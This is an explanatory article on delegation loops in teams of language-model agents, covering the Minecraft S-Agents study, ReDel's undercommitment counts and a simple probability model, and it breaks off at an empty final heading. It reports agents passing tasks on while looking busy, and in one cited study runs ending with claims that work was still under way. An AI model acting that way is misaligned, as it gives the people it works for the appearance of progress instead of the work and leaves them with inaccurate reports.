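# Delegation loops in root-and-leaf teams of language-model agents

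## What are root and leaf agents, and what is a delegation loop?

A delegation loop is a failure in which AI agents on a team keep passing a task on and none of them carries it out, though their constant messages make the team look busy. The agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and many teams consist of a root and leaves. The root agent receives the goal and assigns tasks. The leaf agents carry out the tasks and do not command other agents. *S-Agents* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a study of agent teams in the game Minecraft, gives the best-known description of the loop and proposes the root-and-leaf arrangement as the remedy.

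### Delegation as one more action

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back in. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this software "scaffolding", which includes the agent's tools, memory and means of observing its surroundings. The agent runs in a cycle in which the model works out what to do next, picks an action such as a web search or a file edit, and reads the result, repeating these steps until it gives a final answer or something stops it. This cycle is now so ordinary that *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, counts only one paper in its collection that treats the cycle itself as a subject.

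Delegation is one more action an agent can choose, like running a search. The web-research agent in *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has tools for searching, opening pages and running code, plus a tool named call_sub_agent. When the model picks that tool, it writes a brief that describes the subtask and gives whatever background seems useful. The software then starts a second run of the same model, which receives only the brief. The second run goes through its own cycle of thinking and acting, then writes a report. The first agent receives this report the same way it receives search results, without any of the steps that produced it.

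In some systems, an agent that delegates a task also gives up control of it. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a page of developer documentation, gives the example of a tool named transfer_to_refund_agent, which a customer-service agent uses to pass part of a conversation to a specialist. A companion guide, OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, contrasts this with calling a specialist as a tool. After a handoff, the specialist has control and owns the next reply, whereas a manager that calls a specialist as a tool remains responsible for the answer. This matters for loops because an agent that has handed off a task is no longer waiting for a result, so it is less likely to notice if none arrives.

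In the Minecraft teams, an agent delegates by sending another player a plain-language message. The model writes a queue of actions, and each entry is either a task for the agent itself, such as crafting an item, or an instruction to another player.

### Why teams delegate at all

A second agent uses extra tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, and somebody has to coordinate it. One reason to add it is speed. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a guide to running several copies of its coding agent together, suggests having teammates test competing explanations of a bug at the same time.

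Another reason to delegate is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every page an agent opens uses some of it up. Lan and colleagues point out that finding a single fact can take many turns. A subagent searches in its own fresh window and sends back a summary, which leaves the first agent's window free for planning and checking.

The remaining motive for using a team is specialisation. A Claude Code session can start helpers called subagents, and according to Anthropic's documentation, a developer can give each one its own instructions, a restricted set of tools and a cheaper model. For instance, a subagent that only searches code needs no permission to edit it. OpenAI still advises developers to start with one agent, and Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents over a full team when the steps must happen in sequence.

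Teams are nonetheless widely used. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) describes how the coding company Cursor used swarms of agents, organised as a tree with leaves, to build the database program SQLite from scratch. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documents a command that starts a group of named agents. These agents split a task, work in parallel and share a message board, and a verifier checks the results.

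### The command graph

A command graph is a diagram with a dot for each agent and an arrow from each agent to every agent it may give tasks to. Chen and colleagues compare four arrangements whose command graphs look quite different.

A single agent is one dot with no arrows and does everything itself. In a chain, each agent commands only the next. For example, the first fells trees, the second crafts a wooden pickaxe, and the third uses it to dig stone. In what Chen and colleagues call a graph of agents, every agent may command every other, so a team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1) arrows. A team of four has 12, compared with 3 in a chain of the same size. In a tree, an arrow runs from the root to each leaf and no arrow leaves a leaf, so four agents again have 3 arrows. Taller trees have middle layers that take orders from above and give orders below. Claude Code's subagents, for instance,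 can start their own subagents, down to a depth limit.

Existing agents can pass an order in a circle only if the arrows between them form one. Chains and trees contain no circles. In the fully connected graph, every pair of agents forms a circle, since each may command the other. But an arrow only means that an order is allowed, so a team with all 12 arrows can still avoid loops if whichever agent receives the task does it instead of delegating it.

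Chen and colleagues also include the game world in their diagram, and draw crafting an item as an arrow from an agent to the world. This helps show that agents can pass orders to one another indefinitely, but a pickaxe is made only when one of them acts on the world.

The arrows represent only orders. A leaf doesn't give anyone a task when it tells the root that it has no wood or tells its neighbour where the trees are. The Minecraft leaves could talk to one another but not command. Claude Code's teams work in a similar way: any teammate can message any other by name, and each notifies the lead when it stops, but only the lead manages the team. In practice, an order can be hard to distinguish from a remark, because both are just text. If one leaf writes to another "could you craft the pickaxe?" and the other complies, the first has in effect delegated a task, even if the diagram shows no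 arrow between them. The boundary is firmer in *SearchSwarm*, where delegation requires a tool that the subagents don't have.

### One pickaxe, three loops

Suppose a team needs a wooden pickaxe. There are three ways for the order to keep moving without producing one.

In circular delegation, a task returns to an agent that has already passed it on. Agent A tells agent B to craft the pickaxe, and B, which is also allowed to command A, tells A to craft it, so the exchange changes nothing in the game. Longer circles (A to B to C and back to A) work the same way. This is essentially the loop from the Minecraft study. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), a proposal for coordinating large groups of agents, describes a variant in which two agents hand a task back and forth while each waits for the other to confirm.

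In descending delegation, A creates a new agent, B, instead of turning to an existing one, and instructs it to craft a wooden pickaxe. B creates C with the same instruction, and C creates D. A check for circles in the command graph would find none, because every instruction goes to a new agent. In *LCM*, a paper on memory management for coding agents, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) warn that an agent may hand its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt, and that the subagent may do the same. They present this as a danger to design against, and they observed no runaway delegation in their own tests with their safeguard in place.

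Repeated reassignment can happen even when the tree works as designed. The root orders a leaf to craft the pickaxe, but the leaf has no wood, so it fails and reports the failure. The root then issues the same order again, to the same leaf or to another without wood, and gets the same report. A leaf attempts the task each time, but the attempts keep failing because no agent changes the plan to fetch wood first.

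Circular and descending delegation both depend on agents that pass on the task they received without doing any of it. One such choice does little harm. If each agent passed the task on with probability *q*, independently of the others, the expected number of handoffs before an agent started the work would be *q*/(1 − *q*), which is one at *q* = 0.5 and nine at *q* = 0.9. The handoffs would never end only if *q* were 1. But the agents in a team are often copies of one model, and in a loop they read much the same instruction, so their choices are hardly independent. Whatever led one agent to delegate will probably lead the next to delegate as well.

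### Deadlock, stuck agents and useful repetition

In a deadlock, every agent is waiting for something that another agent holds. The textbook example is the dining philosophers, who sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours and need two forks to eat. If each picks up the left fork first and keeps hold of it, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on this problem. With five agents acting at the same moment and no messages between them, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 percent of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90 percent, compared with 13 percent for agents that chose moves at random. Circular and descending delegation differ from deadlock because no agent is blocked. Any agent able to craft the pickaxe could start at any moment, but each one does something else instead.

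Livelock is the nearest term from classical computing. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses it for agents that continuously react to one another without reaching a stable or productive state, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping aside in the same direction. Circular delegation fits this description well, but descending delegation fits it less well because each agent acts once and the team keeps growing.

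An agent can also get stuck alone, by repeating a search or retrying a step that fails. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles with no effective limit and confirmed 68. Of these, 17 were unlimited retries, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns. Only 5 were in the group that includes delegation, but this is weak evidence that delegation loops are rare. The scanner reads source code, and the study leaves out failures to make progress that show only in what the messages mean. For example, the scanner could miss two agents that keep returning an order for a pickaxe to each other if the program around them had a turn limit.

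In a delegation loop, the next agent receives the same task in the same circumstances. Repeating an order is often necessary to finish the work, however. For example, a root may order a pickaxe, be told there is no wood, order wood, and then order the pickaxe again. The second pickaxe order succeeds because wood is now available. Nested delegation can also work well when each level handles a smaller piece of the job, as in Ehrlich and Blackman's example of an agent that splits a job by code repository, with a further split by file within each repository.

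### Why the failure is easy to miss

A delegation loop is hard to notice because nothing crashes and each message, read alone, looks like ordinary management. For example, "craft a wooden pickaxe" is a reasonable order the first time. An agent that has called a subagent may see nothing until the report comes back, so it cannot tell whether the subagent is working or has passed the task further down. Counts of messages or model calls do not help much, since they rise in both a loop and a productive team. The missing pickaxe would reveal the problem, but only if someone checks the inventory.

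Each handoff in the loop needs at least one model call, so the cost keeps growing. If the agents share a history, each call may include more text than the last. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of their 68 confirmed cases could run up model charges without limit, and that 19 could fill the context window.

Developers may also report delegation loops under different names. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts the problems developers report into categories, including one for coordination and handoff problems, with 62 reports, and another for infinite execution loops. A delegation loop would fit either category, so neither gives a count of delegation loops.

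## What did the Minecraft experiment that reported the loop find?

Chen and colleagues describe the delegation loop only in one illustrated example in an appendix. Their main experiments measured how quickly differently organised teams gather materials. A root with three leaves collected 50 stones in 7.5 minutes, compared with 9.3 minutes for a fully connected team and 29.0 for a chain. But the fully connected team they timed ran on a stronger model that avoided the loop, so these times don't measure the loop's effect.

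Four researchers from Fudan University in Shanghai posted the study in February 2024 and presented it that year at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. At the time, many teams of language-model agents followed a workflow that developers had fixed in advance. In a software project, for example, a designer would always hand over to a programmer. The group wanted agents that could divide up an unfamiliar job themselves, so it gave them no trades, such as miner or builder, and fixed only who could command whom.

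### The arrangements as sets of arrows

Chen and colleagues define a team as a set of agents, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, plus the game world, *p*. An arrow (*x*, *y*) means that *x* acts on *y*, which may be an agent or the world, and gets feedback from it. Each arrangement is then a set of arrows between agents:

| Arrangement | Set of arrows | With three agents, A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of agents | {(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) : *i* ≠ *j*} | A→B, B→A, A→C, C→A, B→C, C→B |
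| Chain of agents | {(*a*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ₊₁)} | A→B, B→C |
| Tree of agents | {(*a*ᵣ, *a*) : *a* is a leaf}, where *a*ᵣ is the root | A→B, A→C |

They object to the graph's cycles, which they call command cycles. The chain has no cycles, but its order of work is fixed. If the agent that digs stone breaks its pickaxe, for example, it can't request a new one from the agent that makes them. In the tree, the root can send any task to any leaf at any time, which keeps some of the graph's flexibility without its cycles.

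The notation contains a small mistake. The researchers give each leaf an empty set of arrows because leaves command nobody, but leaves do mine and build, which should count as an arrow to the world by the study's own definition. The mistake doesn't affect the argument about cycles, which concerns only orders between agents.

Under another rule, each agent takes orders from at most one other. The researchers had noticed that agents behaved erratically when several others gave them orders at once. They wrote the limit as an in-degree, the number of agents that command a given agent, of "less than 1". Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could receive an order, so the intended limit is evidently one. The rule helps with conflicting orders but would not stop a loop by itself. If A and B command only each other, each has a single commander, but they can still send an order for a pickaxe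 back and forth.

### How an order becomes an action

Each agent plans in two steps, each a call to a language model. The task planner reads the recent conversation and the agent's previous plan, then writes the overall objective, a staged plan, and the current task. The action planner turns that task into a queue of short entries. An entry such as "craft 48 planks" is direct execution, while an entry that begins with "inform" and a player's name is delegation. The software works through the queue in order. When the queue is empty, another model call, the progress monitor, assesses progress on the task, and the agent plans again.

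The action planner decides whether to execute or delegate a task largely based on which agent the task names. It is instructed to follow the task planner's assignments and to turn any task that names another agent into an order to that agent.

In one of the study's examples, a human asks the root for a house measuring five blocks by five. The root's task planner works out that the walls need 48 planks, which take 12 logs, and writes that worker A will make them. Since the root is not worker A, its action planner produces an order to worker A. When the order arrives, worker A's task planner writes almost the same sentence, that worker A makes 48 planks from 12 logs. Because the sentence now names the agent itself, its action planner produces a crafting action, and worker A makes the planks.

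The same procedure plausibly explains the loop. Suppose an agent receives an order for a pickaxe and its task planner writes that another agent should craft it. The action planner then turns this into a message, as its instructions require. The agent has finished its queue without acting in the game, and the outcome depends on which agent the recipient's task planner names.

### The pickaxe that nobody crafted

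The loop occurred in the fully connected graph. In an example illustrated by Chen and colleagues, agent 3 asks agent 1 to craft wooden pickaxes, agent 1 asks agent 2 to do it, and agent 2 asks agent 1. They describe the result as "inaction and production halt".

The paper compares this with the same order in a tree. The root tells a leaf to craft a wooden pickaxe, and the leaf starts mining oak logs, the first step towards making one, instead of passing the order to another agent.

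The loop occurred in a fully connected team, not in the tree. The text is easy to misread on this point because it calls the two agents in the loop "leaf agents", even though a fully connected team has no leaves. The figure more clearly labels the loop as a cyclic command in the graph of agents, and shows the tree beside it as the arrangement in which the order led to work.

Chen and colleagues don't report how often the loop occurred. They say that agents in the graph have "a certain probability" of delegating a task, but give no figure. They also don't report how many messages the agents exchanged before somebody stopped the run, or whether any team escaped from a loop without help. The example shows that the loop can happen, but not that fully connected teams usually fail this way.

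The models' temperature setting may have helped the loop persist. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and the researchers set it to zero except where they wanted the agents to chat more freely. At zero, a model that reads the same text twice will usually write the same reply. An agent that passed on the pickaxe order once would therefore probably pass it on again when it came back, unless the conversation or the game had changed enough to alter the plan.

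### The instructions behind the tree

The appendix also contains the prompts that made some agents behave as a root and others as leaves. These matter because the arrows in the diagram took effect mainly through text in this system.

The root's prompt lists its workers and includes an instruction to find work for each of them at every stage. The root should split large jobs, so that an order for 50 logs becomes 25 for each of two workers. It must not invent vague "assistance" tasks, and each worker should have exactly one task at a time. Chen and colleagues say they also steered the root towards assigning tasks to the leaves rather than doing them itself.

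Chen and colleagues tell the leaf agent in its prompt that it is a worker with no employees and should carry out the plan itself. The workshop version of the study includes a matching example for the leaf's action planner, in which they instruct a worker not to generate any entry that includes "inform" and to "only do the task yourself". In the example for the root, they encourage it to use such entries.

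The study describes no software check that would reject an order from a leaf. The team kept its root-and-leaf structure because the leaves followed their instructions.

The prompts also make the pickaxe comparison harder to interpret. When the researchers moved from a graph to a tree, they removed the arrows between leaves and also told the leaves to do their own work. Either change might have prevented the loop. Keeping the graph and telling each agent to carry out any task addressed to it could separate the two effects, but the study did not test this.

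It is also unclear what the agents in the graph were told, because the appendix gives prompts for a root and a leaf but none for a member of a fully connected team. If every member received something like the root's prompt, with all the others listed as its employees, then each was told to keep the others busy, and passing on the pickaxe order would have been a reasonable way to do that. In that case, the loop would have come from the wording of the prompts as much as from the shape of the team.

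Some of the instructions bear on repeated reassignment, where a root keeps issuing a task that cannot succeed. The root is told to revise its plan based on each worker's inventory, and it can move a job from one worker to another. In one example, a leaf fails to mine stone and the root tells it to make a wooden pickaxe first, which is the change of plan needed to break that kind of loop. However, the leaf is told to retry the same plan unchanged if it failed because time ran out. This makes sense for a brief technical fault but could waste a lot of time if the plan itself is the problem.

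### The timed comparison

To compare the arrangements, Chen and colleagues had teams collect 50 stones. The agents started with no equipment but had a library of ready-made skills from Voyager, an earlier system in which a single language-model agent plays Minecraft. The researchers mainly measured the time taken, but they also counted planning rounds, the number of times the average agent went through its planning procedure.

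| Arrangement | Team | Model for planning | Minutes | Planning rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 agents | GPT-3.5 | 29.0 | 4.0 |
| Graph | 3 agents | GPT-4 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| Tree | 1 root and 3 leaves | GPT-4 for the root, GPT-3.5 for the leaves | 7.5 | 3.8 |

The chain was slow because its agents took turns, each mining about a third of the stones while the others waited. We can therefore learn little about delegation from this result.

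The loop occurred in the graph arrangement, where the researchers had originally used GPT-3.5 for planning, as they did for most of the system. Because of the command cycles, they switched the graph's planning to GPT-4, the stronger model, and report that this avoided the problem. The 9.3 minutes therefore come from a graph that was working properly. To measure the effect of the loop, they would have needed to time the GPT-3.5 graph as well and count how many of its runs stalled.

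The cycles went away once a different model did the planning, even though all six arrows between the three agents remained in place. A better model might therefore fix this loop without any change to the team's structure, although one upgrade in one game doesn't show how reliable this would be.

In the tree, only the root needed GPT-4. The leaves planned with GPT-3.5, the model that had looped in the graph, but here they worked on their tasks. Together, the tree and the leaf instructions seem to have made the weaker model usable for most of the team.

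The comparison is weak evidence that a tree is faster than a graph. The tree had four agents and the graph had three. Since the tree's root didn't mine, both teams had three agents available to gather stone, so this is a fair comparison of productive capacity, though not of equally large teams. A tree with three agents in total took 8.6 minutes, and its lead over the graph was 0.7 minutes, down from 1.8 with four agents. The graph also needed fewer planning rounds per agent. The study gives a single time for each arrangement and doesn't report the number of runs or how much the times varied.

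### What extra agents achieved

Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the team. In the table below, the team of one is an agent working alone. In every larger team, one agent is the root and the rest are leaves. The figures are in minutes, and "failed" means the team made no progress for over 40 minutes, with more than five unsuccessful attempts.

| Agents in total | 50 logs | 50 stones | 50 irons |
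|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 6.5 | failed |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.9 | failed |
| 3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | failed |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 15.3 |

A single agent gathered stone faster than any team, including the tree that did best in the comparison of arrangements. The researchers point out that stone is plentiful and only two or three layers down, so one agent can gather it efficiently, while a team has to wait for its slowest member. The leaves also duplicated some of the preparation. In the study's illustration of a similar task, two leaves each gather logs, make a crafting table and craft a pickaxe before mining.

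For iron, only the team of four obtained any result. An agent searching alone could get lost, become trapped behind blocks or never find ore. With more agents searching, one of them was more likely to find some. Once a leaf succeeded, the root gave that leaf the entire iron task. A team of four also gathered 100 irons in 24.3 minutes, and an agent alone failed at that task too.

This is the tree's best result in the study and a good reason to accept the drawbacks of a root. We still can't tell whether the tree was necessary, because the researchers report no times for a graph or a chain on iron. A fully connected team using GPT-4 might have managed it too.

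Judging by the times for wood, the measurements may be noisy. A team of two has only one leaf, so just one agent gathers logs, yet this team took 7.1 minutes, compared with 10.2 for the agent alone. Adding a second leaf raised the time to 8.5. Perhaps the GPT-4 root planned better than the single agent did, or perhaps trees were closer in some runs. Because adding agents moved the times up and down by a minute or more in no clear pattern, the 1.8-minute difference between the graph and the tree is weak evidence that either is faster.

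A second kind of task was to build a shelter with a stone foundation, wooden walls and a stone roof. This was a better test of a root's judgement, since the walls cannot go up before the foundation. The researchers show pictures of a finished shelter and its plan but report no completion times or success rate.

### A comparison that appears twice

The study also reports results for what Chen and colleagues call non-obstructive collaboration, in which each agent reports to the root as soon as it finishes and gets its next task without waiting for the others. Agents working this way took 4.0 minutes and 3.8 planning rounds, compared with 29.0 minutes and 7.5 rounds when they had to wait.

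These are the same four numbers as for the chain and the tree, but two are in the wrong places. In the comparison of arrangements, 7.5 is the tree's time in minutes and 4.0 is the chain's number of planning rounds. Somebody evidently swapped rows and columns when copying the figures.

The mistake overstates the benefit. The text gives the improvement as 6.25 times, which is (29.0 − 4.0)/4.0. With the correct time for the tree, the ratio is 29.0/7.5, so the tree was about 3.9 times as fast as the chain.

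The repeated numbers also suggest that the two tables report one experiment. The chain restricts who can give orders and makes agents wait their turn, while the tree lets them work at the same time, so comparing the two cannot separate the benefit of having a root from the benefit of not waiting.

### Later versions and a later Minecraft team

The latest version of the study, from September 2024, has the same main results as the workshop version and still has the swapped figures. It also introduces another inconsistency, since the text now gives the task in the comparison of arrangements as mining 50 logs, but the results are still labeled 50 stones. Stones must be right, because the 7.5 minutes match the four-agent team's time for stones, and that team needed only 5.1 minutes for logs.

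Chen and colleagues' code repository describes the same system and lists no follow-up study. There appears to be no published replication of the pickaxe loop, so nobody outside their group has established how often GPT-3.5 agents would fall into it under the same conditions.

Agents have since become much better at the game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents into a new world to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The Google DeepMind researchers appointed no leader, assigned no roles, and left the agents to decide how to share the work. The team wrote 2,783 programs to control its characters and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

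In practice, this team was close to a graph of agents, since any player could use the game's chat to ask any other to do something. Ten minutes in, one player proposed a division of labour, and within a minute another replied with a different plan. But the players soon settled into roles. For example, one looked for food and beds, and another mined diamonds.

These equals also acted on each other's requests. One player drowned while carrying all twelve items needed to open the portal to the dragon. Two players told a third where the items lay and when they would disappear, and the third collected them with two and a half minutes to spare. Over the whole run, the players sent 229 messages, or about one for every 12 programs. Faldor and colleagues describe no case in which players passed a task around in a circle.

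Their run fits the earlier observation that GPT-4 avoided command cycles in a fully connected team, but it does not repeat the 2024 experiment. Each player was a capable coding agent with a memory it could share with the team, and had general instructions to keep working while background jobs ran. The researchers report only one run and did not test the same players under a root, so their results don't show whether a tree would have helped the players or slowed them down.

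## Why do agents pass work on instead of doing it, and how often?

Only one published study, *ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024), appears to have counted how often agents pass on a task without doing any of it. Using a rough counting rule, it found that GPT-4o did this in 44.8 percent of runs on one set of tasks and 0.5 percent on another. The study's logs suggest that mistaken beliefs about tools are a common cause, and other evidence suggests that instructions encouraging agents to manage are another cause. Models released in 2026 differ greatly in how often they delegate, but nobody seems to have repeated the count with them.

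### The ReDel experiments

ReDel is a toolkit from the University of Pennsylvania for building teams of agents that grow while they work. The root agent has a tool that creates a new agent, and the text it writes in the call becomes the new agent's instructions. This child can do the work or create a child of its own. In the experiments, each parent waited for its child's answer. Agents gave orders only to new agents, so the only kind of loop that could occur was descending delegation.

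Zhu and colleagues used three benchmarks. FanOutQA contains questions that require reading many Wikipedia articles, such as how many people the world's five largest banks employ in total. TravelPlanner consists of planning trips that fit a budget and other constraints, and WebArena consists of tasks on websites, such as finding the ergonomic chair with the best rating. They ran each benchmark with all agents using GPT-4o and with all agents using GPT-3.5-turbo.

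The root could delegate but had no tools for the task itself. ReDel's *EMNLP Demo Experiments*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, explains that this keeps the root from trying to do too much alone. GPT-4o teams scored 0.494 on FanOutQA when the root had no task tools and 0.429 when it did. A single GPT-4o agent scored 0.394, so delegation helped on average, though some runs went wrong.

Zhu and colleagues then found two recurring mistakes in the logs of successful and failed runs. An agent overcommits when it attempts a task that is too complex for it to do alone. For example, it may open so many pages that the original question drops out of its context window, and then summarise whatever is left. An agent undercommits when it delegates the task it received without doing any work on it. Its child does the same, and the chain grows until it reaches a depth limit or runs out of time. They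 report that this led to failure in all three benchmarks.

They estimated how common each mistake was from the shape of the team. They counted a run as overcommitted if it involved two agents or fewer, and as undercommitted if it contained a chain of three or more agents, each with one child or none.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Undercommitment, GPT-4o | Undercommitment, GPT-3.5 | Overcommitment, GPT-4o | Overcommitment, GPT-3.5 |
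|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FanOutQA | 310 | 11.3% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 40.8% |
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 0.5% | 0% | 41.1% | 96.7% |
| WebArena | 271 | 44.8% | 17.7% | 31.3% | 54.6% |

GPT-4o undercommitted more often than GPT-3.5 on every benchmark, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more inclined to delegate. But in the Minecraft study, a stronger model ended the loop. An important difference is that a Minecraft agent could only turn to a few existing players, while a ReDel agent could always create another child. Still, the conflicting results are a reason not to count on better models to remove the problem.

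The differences between benchmarks are even larger, and the study doesn't explain them. One possible reason is that some tasks are easier to divide. Planning a trip splits naturally into flights, meals and sights, which an agent can delegate separately. A web task is often a single sequence of clicks, so an agent that delegates may pass on the whole task.

### What the counting rule can get wrong

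ReDel's rule is based only on which agent created which, so it can misclassify useful work as undercommitment. An agent might complete part of a job and pass the rest to a successor, which does the same. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes such a run, which had reached depth 70 after 69 handoffs and was still working through a long series of tasks. Each agent passed its full history to the next. ReDel's rule would count this run as undercommitted because the agents form a line.

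Short chains are also ambiguous. The root had no tools, so it had to create a child before any agent could work on the task. If that child unnecessarily passed the task to a grandchild, which then completed it, the team would already be a chain of three. The rule treats this slightly wasteful chain the same as one that never produces anything.

It can also miss undercommitment. Suppose an agent gives the whole task to two children, and each of them gives it to two more. Nobody has done any work, but the team forms a branching tree instead of a line.

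The overcommitment figures have a similar weakness. A root and one child form the smallest team that can use the tools, so a run in which a single child solves an easy task counts as overcommitted. GPT-3.5's 96.7 percent on TravelPlanner mainly shows that it rarely used more than one child.

Zhu and colleagues saw the problem in the logs before they wrote the rule, so it is real. GPT-4o's teams also failed about 80 percent of WebArena tasks, so the suspected chains could all have ended in failure. But the rule's percentages are estimates. ReDel logs every message and tool call, so a more accurate count would check whether each agent in a chain used any tool besides delegation. The logs are public, but no recount appears to have been published.

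### Related failures in other systems

Researchers had noticed similar behaviour before ReDel. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired an agent that gave instructions with an assistant that was supposed to follow them. Sometimes the assistant only repeated the instruction, or promised to act and then did nothing. Some pairs got stuck thanking each other or saying goodbye.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures from several agent frameworks into 14 types. Roughly one in six of the failures was needless repetition of steps, and roughly one in eight was not recognising when to stop. A delegation loop could belong to either type, but so could a lone agent repeating the same search, so we can't tell from these figures how common delegation loops are.

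### Why an agent passes the task on

**Mistakes about tools.** Zhu and colleagues found that undercommitment commonly began when an agent wrongly decided that it lacked the tools for a task and assumed that its child would have them. The root really had no tools, so it was right to reason this way, but its child had them and delegated anyway. An agent that delegates never discovers this mistake, though it soon would if it tried the task.

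**Instructions that favour managing.** An agent may delegate because its prompt encourages it to, as the root agent's prompt did in the Minecraft study. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of this effect. It tests when a main agent calls on subagents, using 166 workplace tasks such as preparing a presentation that surveys research papers. The researchers judged that subagents would help with 89 of the tasks and that the main agent could handle the other 77 efficiently alone.

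In one experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given different sets of subagents and instructions. When it could choose among a planner, an explorer and a coder, it delegated on 9.0 percent of the tasks that needed no help. This rose to 57.1 percent when specialists, such as a financial-market analyst and an office-report builder, replaced the explorer and coder. With the general-purpose subagents restored but a requirement to consult the planner first, the rate was 61.0 percent. Because the model stayed the same, the differences came from the subagents and the accompanying instructions.

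Users don't always see these instructions. In a forum post titled *Manual /subagent invocation incorrectly injects subagent_delegation_context*, a user of the coding tool Cursor complained that when they called an agent by name, the software inserted a request to delegate, and the agent delegated needlessly instead of doing the job. A reply explained that this was intended, because such agents always run as subagents. In *Agent ignores explicit /subagent invocation and fulfills request directly*, another user reported that the software inserted the same kind of request, but the main agent did the work itself. Instructions therefore make delegation more or less likely but don't determine whether it happens.

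Developers can also discourage delegation in an agent's instructions. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) quotes a prompt instructing a coding agent to do urgent work itself when its next step depends on the result.

Agents may pass a task on because there is no shared record of who owns it. An order sent as an ordinary message may not make clear whether the recipient should do the work or delegate it. Without a recorded owner, each agent can reasonably assume that the task belongs to another. The evidence that this causes loops is indirect, but there are clear cases of agents losing track of who is responsible for a task.

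*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of agents in a simulated company. In one run, a developer agent wrote a checklist that was the tester's responsibility, then told the tester to write it. The tester failed because the file already existed. In another, the developer asked the tester to edit a file on a branch (a separate line of work in a code project) that did not exist yet. The tester could not do so, and the developer later created the branch but never repeated the request.

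A task can also go unfinished when a parent passes it to subagents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review large collections of files. Eight of 200 runs with two open-weight models produced no review on the first attempt. Some ended with a message that work was still under way, and others ended before any subagent had delivered its part. All eight succeeded on a second attempt.

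Sometimes an agent delegates to the right teammate, but the software rejects the assignment. A user of CrewAI, a framework for building agent teams, described a case in a forum thread called *Hierarchical Process*. The team had a project manager, a writer and a reviewer. The manager correctly tried to assign a report to the writer, but its delegation tool accepted only the manager's own name. The manager kept trying to delegate or asking for help until the run timed out.

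The user had already listed the workers in the manager's prompt. Another forum member explained that this didn't help because the software often failed to add the workers to the tool's own list, so even a perfectly worded order would fail. The manager had a sound plan but learned nothing from each rejection. The result resembles repeated reassignment, except that the order never reached a worker.

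Any of these causes does limited damage if the next agent does the work itself, but a copy of the same model is likely to pass it on again.

### A small model of passing on

The following calculation illustrates how much this matters, though it uses no data from a real team. Suppose first, as in the earlier example, that each agent passes the task on with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability of exactly *k* passes before someone starts is then *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*), so the average number of passes is *q*/(1 − *q*), as in that example.

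If each agent independently passes the task on with probability *q*, the probability that nobody has started after *n* passes is *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.9, the task is still untouched 35 percent of the time after ten passes and about 0.5 percent of the time after 50. The agents can waste a lot of time, but one of them will eventually do the work.

Identical agents differ from independent ones because they share whatever made the first one delegate. To model this, suppose that *q* varies from task to task but is the same for every agent that receives a given task. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average is still 0.5. But the probability that the task remains untouched after *n* passes is 1/(*n* + 1), or about 9 percent after ten passes, compared with 0.1 percent for independent agents at *q* = 0.5. The average number of passes becomes infinite, because a few tasks have a *q*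 so close to 1 that agents pass them on almost indefinitely.

| Assumption | Average number of passes | Untouched after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent choices, *q* = 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Independent choices, *q* = 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| Shared *q* for each task, all values equally likely | Infinite | 9% |
| Shared *q* for each task, either 0 or 1 with equal probability | Infinite | 50% |

Each pass raises the probability of another. When the agents share the same *q* and all its values are equally likely beforehand, the first agent passes the task on with a probability of one half. After one pass, the probability of another is two thirds, and after ten it is eleven twelfths. In this model, the probability rises because each pass is evidence that the task is one these agents tend to pass on, not because the passes change their behaviour.

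The last row of the table covers models whose output is nearly deterministic. At a temperature of zero, *q* for any particular text is close to either 0 or 1, so an average of 0.5 means that agents start half of the tasks immediately and never start the rest. Both the Minecraft researchers and Yu and colleagues ran agents at this setting. Adding some randomness would pull *q* below 1, so a loop could end by chance, though it might take many passes.

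In practice, the text usually changes a little with each handoff. A circular exchange adds to the conversation each time. ReDel by default blocks an agent from passing on instructions identical to its own, so each parent must at least reword them. Every change gives the next agent some chance of choosing differently.

In ReDel, agents' choices to delegate look more correlated than independent. The root had to delegate, so its child was the first agent that could choose. If children passed the task on in 44.8 percent of WebArena runs and each later agent chose independently at the same rate, only about 4 percent of the resulting chains would continue for another four passes. Zhu and colleagues describe chains that continued until something stopped them, but they don't report how long the chains were, so the comparison is rough.

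### How often current models delegate

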